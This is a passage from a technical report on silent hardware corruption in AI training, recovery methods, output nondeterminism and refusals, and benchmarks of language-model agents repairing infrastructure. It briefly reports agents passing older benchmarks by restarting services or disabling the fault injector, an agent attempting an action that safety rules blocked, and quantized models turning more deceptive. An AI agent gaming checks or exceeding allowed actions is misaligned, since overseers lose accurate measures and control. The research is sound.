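The methods above start from a visible symptom, but silent data corruption may not produce one. Lei and colleagues therefore built a system called AEGIS that checks calculations while training runs. One of its methods uses the fact that there are two ways to add up the results of a matrix multiplication. If A and B are matrices and **1** is a column of ones, then

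(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side multiplies the matrices and then adds up each row of the result. The right side adds up each row of B first, which takes far less work. If A has the single row (2, 3) and B has the rows (1, 4) and (5, 2), the product is (17, 14), which adds up to 31. The rows of B add up to 5 and 7, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 is also 31. If the chip had returned 18 instead of 17, the two sums would have differed.

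AI training rounds its numbers heavily, so the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip. A strict threshold flags harmless rounding, but loosening it means missing real errors. AEGIS reduces the problem by calculating the sums at higher precision. It also compares values that training already computes twice. When the checksum looks wrong, AEGIS repeats the calculation while the GPU is idle and reports corruption only if the results differ.

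During 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, AEGIS found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs while slowing training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days in a job on 10,000 GPUs. The true rate was probably higher, because AEGIS didn't check every operation and only sampled some of those it covered. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar frequency at Google, one event every one to two weeks.

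Removing defective GPUs appears to help. AEGIS found 13 of its 18 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. But GPUs also develop new defects as they age, so a machine that passed its tests when new may no longer be reliable. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 corrupting GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and tracked when confirmed cases first appeared. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of cases. Another 25% appeared within two months of deployment, another 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year.

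Factory tests also miss at least ten times as many defective chips as the industry's target allows, according to a Google abstract quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Severity Of Test Escapes And SDCs Caused By Them (Google)*. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta found silent corruption on about one machine in 1,000. At that rate, a job on 1,200 machines would typically include one affected machine.

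The training loss is a poor guide to these defects. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately altered values during training, monitoring the loss caught 16% of the faults, after an average delay of 127 steps. In one real case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and spiked again in later runs at different steps. A bug in the code would normally have caused a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually found a defective GPU.

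### Gemini's replay check

Google used to need many hours to find a machine that was silently corrupting a large training run, and then had to repeat many steps that might have been affected. For Gemini 2.5, the training software immediately replayed any step with suspicious metrics. Healthy hardware gives the same result each time it runs a deterministic calculation, so a different result on replay suggested a fault. The software then compared checksums from each chip to find where the corruption began. *Gemini 2.5* reports that this usually identified a newly faulty chip within a few minutes, and that the system then excluded the chip from the job.

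The software replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption. At those rates, every 100,000 steps would lead to about 250 replays, with 15 finding corruption and 235 turning out to be false alarms.

The check can be useful even though 94% of its alarms are false, because a false alarm only means repeating one step. There are roughly 17 replays for each genuine detection, so replaying all 250 steps is worthwhile if each detection saves more than about 17 steps of work. Under the old method, one undetected fault could waste hours.

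The same alarm would not justify evicting a chip, much less deleting a checkpoint that the software had flagged as possibly corrupt. Evicting chips on the alarm alone would remove about 16 healthy chips for each faulty one, and the deleted checkpoints might be impossible to recover. A controller can tolerate many false alarms when the response is a harmless test that uses few resources, but it needs much stronger evidence for an action that it can't undo. Google's system gets this evidence from the replay before it excludes anything.

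A diagnostic test can also cause problems. Wan and colleagues traced one slowdown to NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, which had removed a setting that locked the GPUs' clock speed, so the GPUs ran too slowly.

The estimate of one corrupted step in 6,700 covers only corruption that first made the metrics look suspicious. These figures don't show how much corruption the check missed. Lowering the threshold would catch more of it but require more replays.

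### Can a faulty machine judge itself?

A chip's status reports are little help with silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in their status registers, performance counters, temperatures or clock speeds. They also found no relationship between the corruption and the number of memory errors the hardware had corrected.

Running a test on the chip works better, but reported detection rates vary widely. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's tool finds 70% of GPUs with silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues found that hardware diagnostic tools detected 30% of confirmed cases. In a trial by Lei and colleagues, the vendor's tests caught two of eight faulty machines. Lei and colleagues attribute their lower figure mainly to earlier screening, which had already removed the GPUs that such tests can catch.

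Standard tests miss so many defects because some chips fail only on particular operations and values. Among the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, some gave a wrong result every time they replayed the problem workload, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Closer observation can also make a defect harder to detect. When the researchers recorded the calculations in more detail, two of the GPUs made fewer errors, probably because the recording changed the timing.

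The best check for a faulty part is to run the same work on different hardware and compare the results. ByteDance's SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues describe, does this when training looks suspicious. It divides the job into two copies, gives both the same data and compares compact fingerprints of the values passed between pipeline stages. If the fingerprints differ, it runs a third copy on spare machines to find which of the first two is wrong. The controller removes the suspect group, and training resumes within an hour. Engineers then identify the exact GPU offline in less than another hour.

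SDCHunter found 40 defective GPUs in production. Zheng and colleagues report that it detects 100% of confirmed cases, but confirmed cases exclude any defective GPU that every method missed. It detected 91% of the faults that the researchers introduced. The method would fail if every copy made the same mistake, although this is unlikely when the faults are independent.

Google's Ironwood chip can check its own calculations for errors. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* explains that the unit that multiplies matrices can test itself in the factory and during use. A second mechanism checks the vector unit, which handles most other calculations in parallel lanes. When the chip has idle capacity, this mechanism randomly selects operations from odd-numbered lanes and repeats them on even-numbered ones. A mismatch reveals an error, and the check doesn't slow the program.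 Google reports that it has found defective units that passed all other tests, but doesn't publish how many, or how often the mechanism raises a false alarm. Because both lanes are on the same chip, a disturbance could affect them identically and go undetected.

A mismatch doesn't always mean the hardware is faulty. AEGIS once flagged what looked like silent corruption, but the cause was a bug in the training software that wrote data to the wrong place in memory. AEGIS also missed at least one faulty GPU because the GPU corrupted a part of the calculation that AEGIS didn't monitor. A separate statistical check gave 21 warnings, of which 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Another six came from a single GPU over a month, but existing tests couldn't reproduce the problem. Three of the remaining four occurred early in training, when unusual values are common.

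Researchers also disagree about where corruption begins. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source in their cases because error-correcting circuits protect it. But AEGIS caught a single flipped bit in GPU memory that those circuits had missed. A controller that assumed memory was sound because the circuits reported no error would have missed this fault too.

In all these systems, conventional software makes the comparisons. If a language-model agent ran on the chips it was diagnosing, the fault could corrupt its reasoning as well as the evidence. The controller should therefore run on separate hardware, and its evidence should include results from machines not suspected of being faulty.

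Independent checks are just as important when a machine returns to service. After the diagnostic tool flagged a GPU for a memory fault, Lei and colleagues rebooted the GPU, and it passed every offline test. A month later, it corrupted training again, and the tool found the same fault.

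## Does the model still behave as tested after the change?

A controller can remove the faulty machine and restore the service but still change what the model computes. Some recovery methods reproduce the original calculation exactly, others round the numbers differently, and a few skip part of the calculation by design.

Whether testing covers a repair also depends on when the repair happens. Developers test a model after training it, so those tests cover the effects of any repair made during training. A repair made after deployment comes too late for those tests, and users may get answers from a configuration that nobody has tried.

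### Exact recovery

Leto, which restarts a crashed training process on the same chips, aims for exact recovery. Kim and colleagues define this as matching the model state and loss of an undisturbed run after every completed step, whenever the crash occurs. This requires the same data order, random numbers and settings, as well as deterministic calculations. They set this strict standard because small disturbances can lead training to a different model without anyone noticing, and engineers struggle to trace them afterwards.

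Exact recovery is harder when a job continues on fewer chips. The remaining chips must either process fewer examples per step or divide the same examples differently, and both change the sums that produce the gradients.

### Approximate recovery

Hu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *MeCeFO* that training does not require exact gradients. Each step uses a random sample of the data, so its gradient is only an estimate, and a little more error in it need not harm the finished model.

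When a node fails, MeCeFO assigns that node's layers to a neighbouring node in the same data-parallel group. The neighbour copies the missing parameters and optimizer state from another group. This doubles the neighbour's work and would make the rest of its group wait, so MeCeFO reduces the neighbour's work in the backward pass, the part of a training step that works back through the layers to calculate gradients. Each layer has an attention module, which relates the words of a text to one another, and a feed-forward module, which processes each word separately.

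- Attention: the neighbour skips these modules in the backward pass. The job takes the gradients for their parameters from the unaffected groups only.
- Memory: the neighbour stores only the input to each feed-forward module and recalculates the intermediate values when it needs them. This is exact, but it adds about a third to the module's computation.
- Feed-forward gradients: the neighbour approximates these by keeping only the r strongest directions of each parameter matrix. For an m × n matrix and b words, the work falls to r/m + r/n + r/b of the original. If m and n are 4,096, b is 8,192 and r is 128, that is about 8%.

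Hu and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 32 GPUs and simulated node failures. In the harshest test, a node failed every half hour and took two hours to return. This slowed training of the largest model by 4.18%, compared with 20.84% and 28.09% for two systems that keep the calculation exact. The test was extreme, because at the failure rate of Kokolis and colleagues' larger cluster, a job of this size would lose a node only about once every 38 days.

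The loss of quality was small. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, rose from 14.92 to 15.16 for the largest model. A model with 1 billion parameters averaged 0.536 on four question-answering tests, compared with 0.537 without failures. None of these tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Hu and colleagues also prove that MeCeFO converges at the same rate as ordinary training, with the average squared gradient shrinking in proportion to 1/√(nT), where n is the number of data-parallel groups and T is the number of steps. The proof assumes that the squared error in the gradient never exceeds a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the squared gradient. In one training run this fraction stayed below 0.6, so δ was at least 0.4. The guarantee weakens as δ falls. When δ is 0.4, guaranteeing the same result could take up to ten times as many steps as with no error,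 though the experiments did far better than this worst case.

MeCeFO seems to preserve average quality, but it produces a different model than an undisturbed run would have. It also makes hidden faults harder to find, because engineers can no longer treat every departure from the expected loss as a sign of a fault.

### Why the same model can give different answers

A deployed model can give a different answer even when its parameters haven't changed. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, BF16 represents numbers only in steps of about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If either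 small number is added to 1 first, the total stays at 1, because each is less than half a step. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

Chips split long sums into blocks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests a chip processes together. The split also depends on the type of chip. A repair can change the batch size, because when one copy of a model fails, the other copies receive more requests and their batches grow. It can also change the type of chip, because a spare machine may have a different one.

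Batch sizes also vary with load when there is no fault. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), considers this variation the main reason language-model services give different answers to the same prompt. A larger batch after a repair is therefore new only if it exceeds the usual range.

A tiny rounding difference can change a model's output when two possible next words are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The two answers diverged from that word onwards.

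Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often a model's output changes when it runs on a different chip. They ran three models on three generations of NVIDIA chip, using four sets of problems and always choosing the most probable token (a word or part of one). Depending on the model and the problem set, the text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of problems. On a single chip, changing which requests shared a batch altered 6% to 25% of answers in ten of the twelve tests and none in the other two.

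These rates are high because a long answer has many chances to diverge. If the probability of a different choice is p for each token, an answer of L tokens differs with probability

1 − (1 − p)^L.

Cooper and colleagues' measurements imply a roughly 0.3% chance that any given token differs between chips. At that rate, about 60% of 300-token answers and 95% of 1,000-token answers would differ.

A model often reaches the same result even when its text differs. Yuan and colleagues compared accuracy across 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points. The largest standard deviation, 9.15 points, came from a reasoning model on a competition with only 30 problems, where it equals fewer than three problems.

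Engineers can remove most of this variation by calculating in FP32 or by fixing the order of addition, though this is slower. With a fixed order, results still differed between chips on only one problem in one of the twelve tests Cooper and colleagues ran. Cooper and colleagues haven't tried this on chips from other manufacturers.

They also found a cause of variation unrelated to hardware. One model's prompt template inserted the current date, so a test that ran past midnight gave the model different prompts. Until they fixed the date, the resulting variation looked like a difference between chips in up to 37.6% of cases.

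### Do refusals change too?

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batch size affects a model's refusal of harmful requests. In three small models, an automatic scorer found changes in 0.51% of safety tests and 0.14% of ordinary ones. When he checked 63 of the apparent changes by hand, only 17 were real, which reduced the overall rate to about 0.16%.

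A larger test of 15 models found no general tendency for safety answers to change more often than other answers. Between zero and 2.39% of safety answers changed, depending on the model, with 159 changes towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. The models whose text varied most also changed their refusals most often, so a simple test of output stability can show which models need closer checking.

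Changes in batch size therefore seem to pose little risk to safety behaviour. This evidence comes from a single-author workshop paper whose most detailed tests used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so the rate could differ for a large commercial model.

### Changing the model itself

Other responses to a fault would change the model itself as well as its rounding. For example, an operator short of chips could use quantization, which stores the parameters in fewer bits to save memory. None of the repair systems described above does this, but it can affect safety considerably. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), a model in a 4-bit format became more deceptive and complied with more unsafe requests while still following instructions coherently.

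Ordinary accuracy tests may miss a change in the model's behavior. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compares five models at three levels of precision. The model that held up best on medical multiple-choice questions did not hold up equally well on refusals. Another model's refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell from 10.2% to 7.3%. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can also sometimes strengthen a model's tendency to refuse.

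Falling back to a smaller model is a bigger change than quantization, because the replacement has different parameters and may have had different safety training. At the same 16-bit precision, the five models in the clinical comparison refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful requests, a wider range than any effect of quantization. These figures only show how much a substitution could matter, because the five weren't different sizes of the same model.

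Mixture-of-experts models raise a similar problem when a failed chip held the only copy of some experts. Huawei's ReviveMoE can block the missing experts and send each piece of text to the next-best ones. Li and colleagues tested this by disabling some experts in a DeepSeek model. The table shows the results when they disabled the experts that each test used most.

| Share of experts lost | Average of ten scores | Grade-school mathematics |
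|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.641 |
| 1/32 | 0.681 | 0.650 |
| 1/8 | 0.663 | 0.540 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.318 |
| 1/2 | 0.542 | 0.111 |

Losing 1/32 of the experts, the share one chip holds when 32 chips divide them, made almost no difference. With larger losses, mathematics scores fell much more than the average. Refusals could degrade in the same way, but none of the tests covered them.

*Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* applies a stricter standard, under which a system with unreachable experts is no longer running the intended model. Its recovery software must restore three conditions before service resumes: chips send data only to working chips, every expert is on at least one working chip, and the routing tables match the new arrangement. The software fetches missing experts from other GPUs or from ordinary memory. In a test with one failure, recovery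 paused the service for 11 seconds, about as long as ReviveMoE takes when it continues without the experts. An operator who keeps spare copies in memory therefore has little reason to serve an incomplete model.

### What happened to Claude in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three infrastructure bugs made answers from its Claude models worse for several weeks. These were engineering errors, not autonomous repairs, but a repair controller also redirects traffic and changes server configurations, and could make similar mistakes.

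- Misrouting: from 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.
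- Misconfiguration: from 25 August, a faulty setting on TPU servers occasionally made unlikely tokens highly probable. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.
- Compiler bug: new code for choosing tokens exposed an old bug in the software that translates programs for TPUs. The system sometimes dropped the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

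Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests the last two bugs affected.

Anthropic's engineers had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and they normally release changes to a small group first. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were too noisy. Symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. User complaints eventually led to the investigation. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

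### Which configurations to test beforehand

Kadadekar recommends testing a model on the exact software and batch settings that will serve users. For a system that repairs itself, this means testing every configuration the controller is allowed to choose. Engineers usually know these configurations in advance.

| Configuration after the repair | Tests beforehand | Checks before it takes traffic |
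|---|---|---|
| Same chip type and number format, usual batch sizes | The normal release tests | Parameters intact, a few answers match stored ones |
| Different chip type or larger batches | Accuracy and refusals on that chip, at the largest batch | Token probabilities close to stored values |
| Lower precision | Full capability and safety tests for each format | Correct format loaded, same fixed prompts |
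| Missing experts | Full tests at the largest permitted loss, including heavily used experts | Which experts are missing, share within the limit |
| Smaller model | Its own full safety tests | Correct model loaded, safety filters running |

The number of configurations to test grows quickly. Yuan and colleagues had 12 from just two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes. Fixing the order in which numbers are added makes many configurations produce the same output, so it can reduce the testing needed and make answers repeatable.

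### Checks before traffic returns

A recovery that takes ten seconds leaves no time for a full safety evaluation, but the system can quickly confirm that the right parameters are loaded and every expert is reachable. It can also run a fixed calculation and compare the result with a stored one. Cooper and colleagues used a test of this kind to compare chips. The test requires an exact match only when the order of addition is fixed; otherwise, it has to allow for normal rounding.

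Test prompts should go directly to each repaired server rather than through the normal routing. If 0.8% of requests go to a badly configured server and 100 test prompts are sent through the router, there is a 45% chance that none of them will reach that server.

A short test can only reveal large changes. If a repair altered 0.16% of refusals, a set of 200 prompts would show no change about 73% of the time, so engineers need to measure small effects beforehand with thousands of prompts. After the quick checks, the repaired system can start with a small share of traffic while the longer evaluations run on the live servers.

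## How well do language-model agents repair infrastructure?

Unlike the recovery systems described so far, language-model agents choose the repair themselves. Researchers have tested them mostly on cloud software. The best agents fix about three-quarters of faults that arrive one at a time, but when faults overlap, they fix very few in time. There is much less evidence about accelerators and network hardware.

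### What an agent adds to fixed rules

Engineers used machine learning to manage computer systems before language models arrived. In their survey of papers published from 2020 to 2024, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) explain that the older tools needed structured logs, often worked on only one software system and could do only one task at a time. At the repair stage, most only sent the incident to the right team or recommended a solution. A language model can read free-text logs directly, write scripts and call other tools. If no rule covers a fault, an agent can form a hypothesis, run a query to test it and change its plan.

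This flexibility also makes an agent less predictable. It may run different commands when the same fault recurs, and it can settle on a plausible but wrong explanation. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems and found that all the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the anomaly the agent was pursuing. A wrong diagnosis can also do more damage than under fixed rules, because an agent may not be limited to a set list of repairs.

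### One repair from alert to verification

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces a repair in Online Boutique, a demonstration shop with 11 small services. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across a cluster, manages the services. The test software breaks the checkout service by pointing it to a bad version of its program.

1. Alert: the fault begins at minute 62, while four others are active. Nobody tells the agent, which sees only a stream of alerts from all five.
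2. Diagnosis: fixed rules group the related alerts. A language model then identifies the checkout service and the bad version as the cause.
3. Action: at minute 65, the agent returns the service to its previous version.
4. Verification: an automatic health check passes by minute 70. It keeps passing until minute 72, when the test software would have removed the fault anyway.

Claude Code encountered the same type of fault in another application and also identified the right service. However, it first made two configuration changes that didn't help and attempted a third, which the benchmark's safety rules blocked. It restored the previous version only two minutes before the fault was due to end, which was too late for the service to recover.

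### Scores on tests that require a repair

Many benchmarks test only diagnosis. The three in the table run a live application, introduce faults and check whether the agent has fixed them. The AIOpsLab result comes from *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and covers only the 13 of the benchmark's 86 tasks that require a repair. The SREGym results come from runs without distracting background events.

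| Benchmark | Agent | Model | Faults repaired | Repaired with a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab (March 2026) | The benchmark's own | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.9% | Tested separately |
| SREGym (May 2026) | Stratus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| SREGym | Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| SREGym | Codex | GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| SREGym | Stratus | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 27.4% |
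| SRE-Marathon (September 2026) | Runbook (fixed rules) | None | 2.4% | 0% |
| SRE-Marathon | Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.3% | 0% |
| SRE-Marathon | Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 1.7% | under 1% |

The gap between results on SREGym and SRE-Marathon comes largely from their design. SREGym presents one problem at a time and allows up to 30 minutes. SRE-Marathon introduces about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and removes each after four to twelve minutes. With every method, the median successful repair took nearly seven minutes or longer, so many faults disappeared before an agent could have fixed them, whereas real faults would have remained. Tian and colleagues designed SRE-Marathon as a stress test, not as a typical hour.

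A simple agent using Kimi K2.5 handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish in runs with five faults, 6.7% with ten and none with about sixty. The runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not be the only reason for the decline.

The comparison with fixed rules is more informative because every method was tested on the same faults. The runbook, which follows fixed rules and uses no language model, had the highest repair rate. It came second on the overall score, which gives equal credit for grouping the alerts, finding the cause and fixing it, with 33.5 out of 100 to Keep-agent's 41.3. Keep-agent also uses rules to group alerts.

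Tian and colleagues also measured the effect on users by comparing the amount of failed or slow traffic with that in a run where nobody intervened. Four agents using Kimi K2.5 increased it by 24% to 50%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four reduced it by 6% to 23%. The runbook increased it by 11%. A high repair score therefore doesn't guarantee that users benefit.

Older benchmarks can overstate an agent's ability. Clark and colleagues report that a program can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in the ITBench benchmark just by repeatedly restarting services, which clears the alert without fixing the defect. In both ITBench and AIOpsLab, an agent can also find and disable the program that creates the fault. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83.3% of faults on 34 problems adapted from these two benchmarks, but only 59.0% on 13 new types of problem, including hardware faults and failures with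 more than one cause.

The SRE-Marathon tests had a budget of less than $8 per run, so more expensive models might do better. The SREGym tests used models from several months ago.

### Fixing a fault without understanding it

Agents often make a successful repair after a wrong diagnosis. Claude Code diagnosed 72.6% of SREGym problems correctly. It repaired 83.6% of those and 54.1% of the ones it had misdiagnosed, which gives its overall repair rate:

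0.726 × 0.836 + 0.274 × 0.541 ≈ 0.755.

About one in five of its successful repairs therefore followed a wrong diagnosis. For Stratus with the same model, it was three in ten.

Sometimes an agent recognises a symptom and applies the usual remedy, which happens to work. In other cases it keeps trying. Stratus averaged 3.82 attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.88 when it was right.

A repair that works by luck may be good enough for a software fault if the service stays healthy. It is more worrying for hardware, because a restart can hide an intermittent defect and leave the chip in service, as with the retries at ByteDance.

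Brief, harmless disturbances made diagnosis harder for every agent Clark and colleagues tested. Claude Code's rate of correct diagnoses fell from 72.6% to 62.6%, but its repair rate barely changed. The repair rate of Stratus, using the same model, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%.

### Does simulating a repair first make it safer?

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, a system in which a language model proposes repairs and conventional software decides whether to carry them out. The model must choose from five actions: restarting a service, draining it of work, shifting its traffic, limiting its requests or restoring an earlier configuration.

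The software simulates each proposal on a simplified copy of the system. It then estimates the blast radius, which is how much of the system the action could affect:

B = Σ w(s) × p(s)

The blast radius of an action is the sum of w(s) × p(s) over services up to three links from the target. For each service s, w(s) is its traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s) is the share of a simulated minute during which the action would degrade it. If a restart would degrade one service with a weight of 0.8 for half the minute and another with a weight of 0.5 for a fifth of it, the blast radius is 0.4 + 0.1, or 0.5.

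The software combines this with the action's reversibility, r, which measures how easily the action can be undone. Restoring a configuration has a value of 0.9 and a restart has 0.1. The resulting "rollback confidence" is

1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r),

where B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for that incident. If the result is at least 0.6, the repair goes ahead automatically. Otherwise, a person reviews it.

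Because this formula scores each action relative to the other proposals, the system can approve a disruptive restart and hold back a milder one. A restart with a blast radius of 0.4 passes if another proposal has a blast radius of 1, since 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 is 0.64, whereas a restart with a blast radius of 0.1 fails if it is the sole proposal, since its confidence is then 0.1.

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a social-network application with 30 pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs software. They introduced each of five fault types 100 times. The "collateral damage" row shows the percentage of previously unaffected services that got worse after the repair.

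| | Model acts directly | Fixed rules | Five actions, no simulation | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Mean time to recover | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Simulation explains only part of the fall in collateral damage from 25.6% to 5.2%. Limiting the model to five actions accounts for 11.4 of the 20.4 percentage points, and simulation and human review together account for the other nine. Because people reviewed 35% of the actions, the 87.4% recovery rate doesn't measure fully autonomous repair.

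The added time of about eight seconds probably doesn't include human review. GuardedAct took 8.8 seconds longer than the version without simulation, and the simulation itself took 8.2 seconds. The remaining 0.6 seconds leaves almost no time for someone to review a third of the actions.

The results for different thresholds are also hard to reconcile. With a threshold of 0.3, only 5% of actions went to a person and recovery reached 94%. But removing the check cut recovery by 14 to 20 points, a surprisingly large effect for a check that stops so few actions.

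Cai and colleagues describe the baseline only as a "GPT-4-level" model, so a current model might cause less damage when acting directly. They also assume that the system has already diagnosed the fault well enough to identify the right service. The SREGym agents often lacked such a diagnosis, and without one GuardedAct could still run a harmless-looking repair on the wrong service.

### Separating diagnosis from execution

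Yang and colleagues' AOI limits what each of its agents can do. An "Observer" plans the investigation but cannot run commands. A "Probe" can run commands that read the system's state, and an "Executor" can change that state using commands from an approved list. A fourth agent condenses their output for the Observer. A diagnostic mistake therefore can't change the system unless the Executor acts on it.

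Three systems using the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, attempted the 13 repair tasks in AIOpsLab. The benchmark's own agent completed one, Stratus completed three and AOI completed seven. AOI separates permissions, but it also manages memory differently from the other two, so the separation may not explain the whole improvement. Thirteen tasks is also a very small sample.

AOI's results varied greatly between runs. With Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run locally, AOI solved 66.3% of all tasks in at least one of five attempts but only 38.6% in an average attempt. On repair tasks, the figures were 46.2% and 23.1%. The average is the better guide to performance on a live system, where a failed first attempt may already have changed the system's state.

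Training AOI's Observer raised the system's success at detecting faults on unseen tasks from 65.5% to 90.9%, but its repair rate stayed at 14.3%. The researchers explain that the repair commands still came from the Executor, which they hadn't trained.

### A production system without incident counts

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, by Malik (2026) of Microsoft's Azure networking group, describes agents that repair routers, switches and other network devices at a major cloud provider. One agent classifies the incident, another plans the repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and reverses the change if the check fails.

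Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories, make unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases and have caused "zero critical incidents". But Malik doesn't give the number of incidents or repairs, and describes the period only as "multiple months".

Zero critical incidents means little without the number of repairs. If n independent repairs cause no critical incidents, the 95% upper confidence limit p on the incident rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n. That limit is about 3% after 100 repairs and 0.03% after 10,000.

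The 90% figure also covers the faults where agents have the least advantage over fixed rules. The system follows playbooks based on how engineers resolved similar incidents, and people still handle unfamiliar failures.

### Agents in accelerator clusters

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents for networks and cloud services up to August 2026. It reports fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change a system. In accelerator clusters, even the evidence on diagnosis comes mostly from individual cases.

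One SREGym problem shows why success with software may not carry over to hardware. A node's disk occasionally failed to read data. In three runs with Stratus and Claude Code, no diagnosis scored above 0.22, below the pass mark of about 0.78. Every agent blamed the application, and none suggested a standard disk check.

An early agent for AI clusters came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In *Enhancing Cluster Resilience*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave a language model diagnostic tools and a database of past cluster failures, and tested its knowledge with 150 questions. In one simulation, they slowed a GPU, and the agent found and fixed the problem within minutes, compared with their estimate of nearly an hour for a senior engineer. One simulated fault isn't enough to estimate how often the agent would make the wrong repair.

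Some later systems give the model a narrower task. In *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025), the software runs a binary search on a job's log to find the first error, then gives the model the surrounding text, for example 500 lines. The model classifies the cause as the infrastructure, the training framework or the user's code. For an infrastructure fault, it also identifies the likely component, and automated recovery follows. This could help with ambiguous errors such as the illegal memory accesses at ByteDance.

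*SIGMA* (2025) describes a system for training on newly introduced accelerators in which several agents look for a faulty node. The agents test a suspicion against data such as network counters, and the system treats their conclusion as a hypothesis until real-world results confirm it. After a new type of failure, language models also write a detection rule so that the system can recognise it immediately the next time.

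AMD provides the most detailed examples. *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026) describes five cases in which a coding tool, either Claude Code or Cursor, followed written diagnostic procedures. Three of the cases show what an agent can contribute.

- Slow network links: a job on 192 GPUs slowed by 23% without any error message. The agent found network trouble on four nodes, and a person restarted the job without them. Speed rose from 2,520 to 3,287 tokens per GPU per second. The result confirms that the problem lay among those four nodes, but not that all four were faulty.
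- False crash report: the training software reported that two tasks had crashed. The agent noticed that one of them had logged its own supposed death. Power readings showed that both had kept working, so evicting their nodes would have removed healthy machines.
- No fault at all: another job slowed down although every hardware reading was normal. The agent traced the change to the model itself, which had started distributing work among its experts in a way that needed more communication.

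The agent did not repair any hardware in these cases. AMD denied it access to the scheduler, so it couldn't start, cancel or change jobs. The cases also come from AMD's account of its own tool, and all five ended successfully. Huang and Gu acknowledge that several cases needed repeated analysis and correction, that simultaneous faults are harder to diagnose, and that people should confirm any recommendation with serious consequences.

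### Does any model manage its own hardware?

No published deployment appears to involve a language model reallocating the chips it runs on. AMD's agent does not appear to be an exception, since the models behind Claude Code and Cursor normally run on other companies' servers. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a review of the infrastructure that serves language models, lists autonomous control by multiple agents as a topic for future research. A company could still be running such a system without disclosing it.

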